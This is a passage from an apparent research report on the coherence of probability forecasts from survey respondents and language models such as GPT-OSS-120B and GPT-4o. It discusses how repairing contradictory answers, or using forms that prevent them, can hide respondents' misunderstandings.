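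Questions that connected several events produced more contradictions. Adding questions about two stocks' joint movements raised GPT-OSS-120B's guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the average in the basic test. Part of such an increase could come from asking more questions, because each extra answer could contradict an earlier one. Andrews and Sarkar therefore compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how closely they were linked. The closely linked sets gave profits 0.001 higher for two stocks and 0.002 higher for two days. These differences are small in absolute terms, but they suggest that a model that gives consistent forecasts about one milestone may still contradict itself about several.

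Random variation doesn't explain most of the incoherence. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little. Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. Telling the model that the user had drunk coffee that morning, or that their phone battery was at 70%, significantly increased its contradictions, and the worst of the seven remarks tested increased them about tenfold.

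Neither study set out to test dates for AI milestones, but Andrews and Sarkar did ask about a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. They found profits of 0.008, 0.007 and 0.008, which are three to four times the next-day figure but show no increase between two and ten years. The long-range prompts also contained extra conditions, which could account for some of the difference from the next-day figure.

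The test by Paleka and colleagues that is closest to forecasting AI milestones uses 900 questions that resolve by 2028. Their examples of questions with that deadline include whether Canada will adopt a national AI policy, which concerns AI but not its capabilities. On this set, GPT-4o with written reasoning failed 7% of the checks that include the deadline rule but 66% of the conditional-probability checks. A model could therefore give an AI milestone probabilities that always rise with later dates and still give badly inconsistent probabilities for one milestone conditional on another.

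### What forced consistency hides

Contradictory answers are useful evidence that a respondent misunderstood a question or hasn't thought about it, and repairing them removes that evidence. Suppose an ESPAI respondent answers 50%, 30% and 20% for HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Isotonic repair changes all three answers to 33%. But if the respondent was mistakenly dividing 100% among three periods, they meant 50%, 80% and 100%.

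If HLMI then arrives in year 15, the total squared error is 1.38 for the original answers, 1.00 for the repaired ones and 0.29 for the answers the respondent meant to give. The repair reduces the error, as guaranteed, but it also makes a misreading look like a considered forecast. Fitting a gamma curve would hide the mistake too, because the curve can only rise.

Forms that prevent contradictions have a similar problem. If a histogram only accepts answers that total 100%, careful and careless respondents will look equally coherent. Collins and colleagues found that coherence weighting works less well when the method of asking makes coherence trivial. When Andrews and Sarkar asked the language model GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events in a single message, its incoherence fell almost to zero. The model may have reasoned better with the full list, or it may only have made the numbers add up.

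A wide enough gap between buying and selling prices can also hide contradictions in a market's prices, because it removes the guaranteed profit from trading on them. Cotton points out that such a market is free of arbitrage but correspondingly uninformative, because the gap makes the market maker's incoherence look like uncertainty.

The objection is strongest against repairs that discard the original answers. If a form makes people correct their own contradictions, as LEAP's does, but also saves their first answers, researchers can still see who contradicted themselves and take that into account when weighting each person's forecasts.
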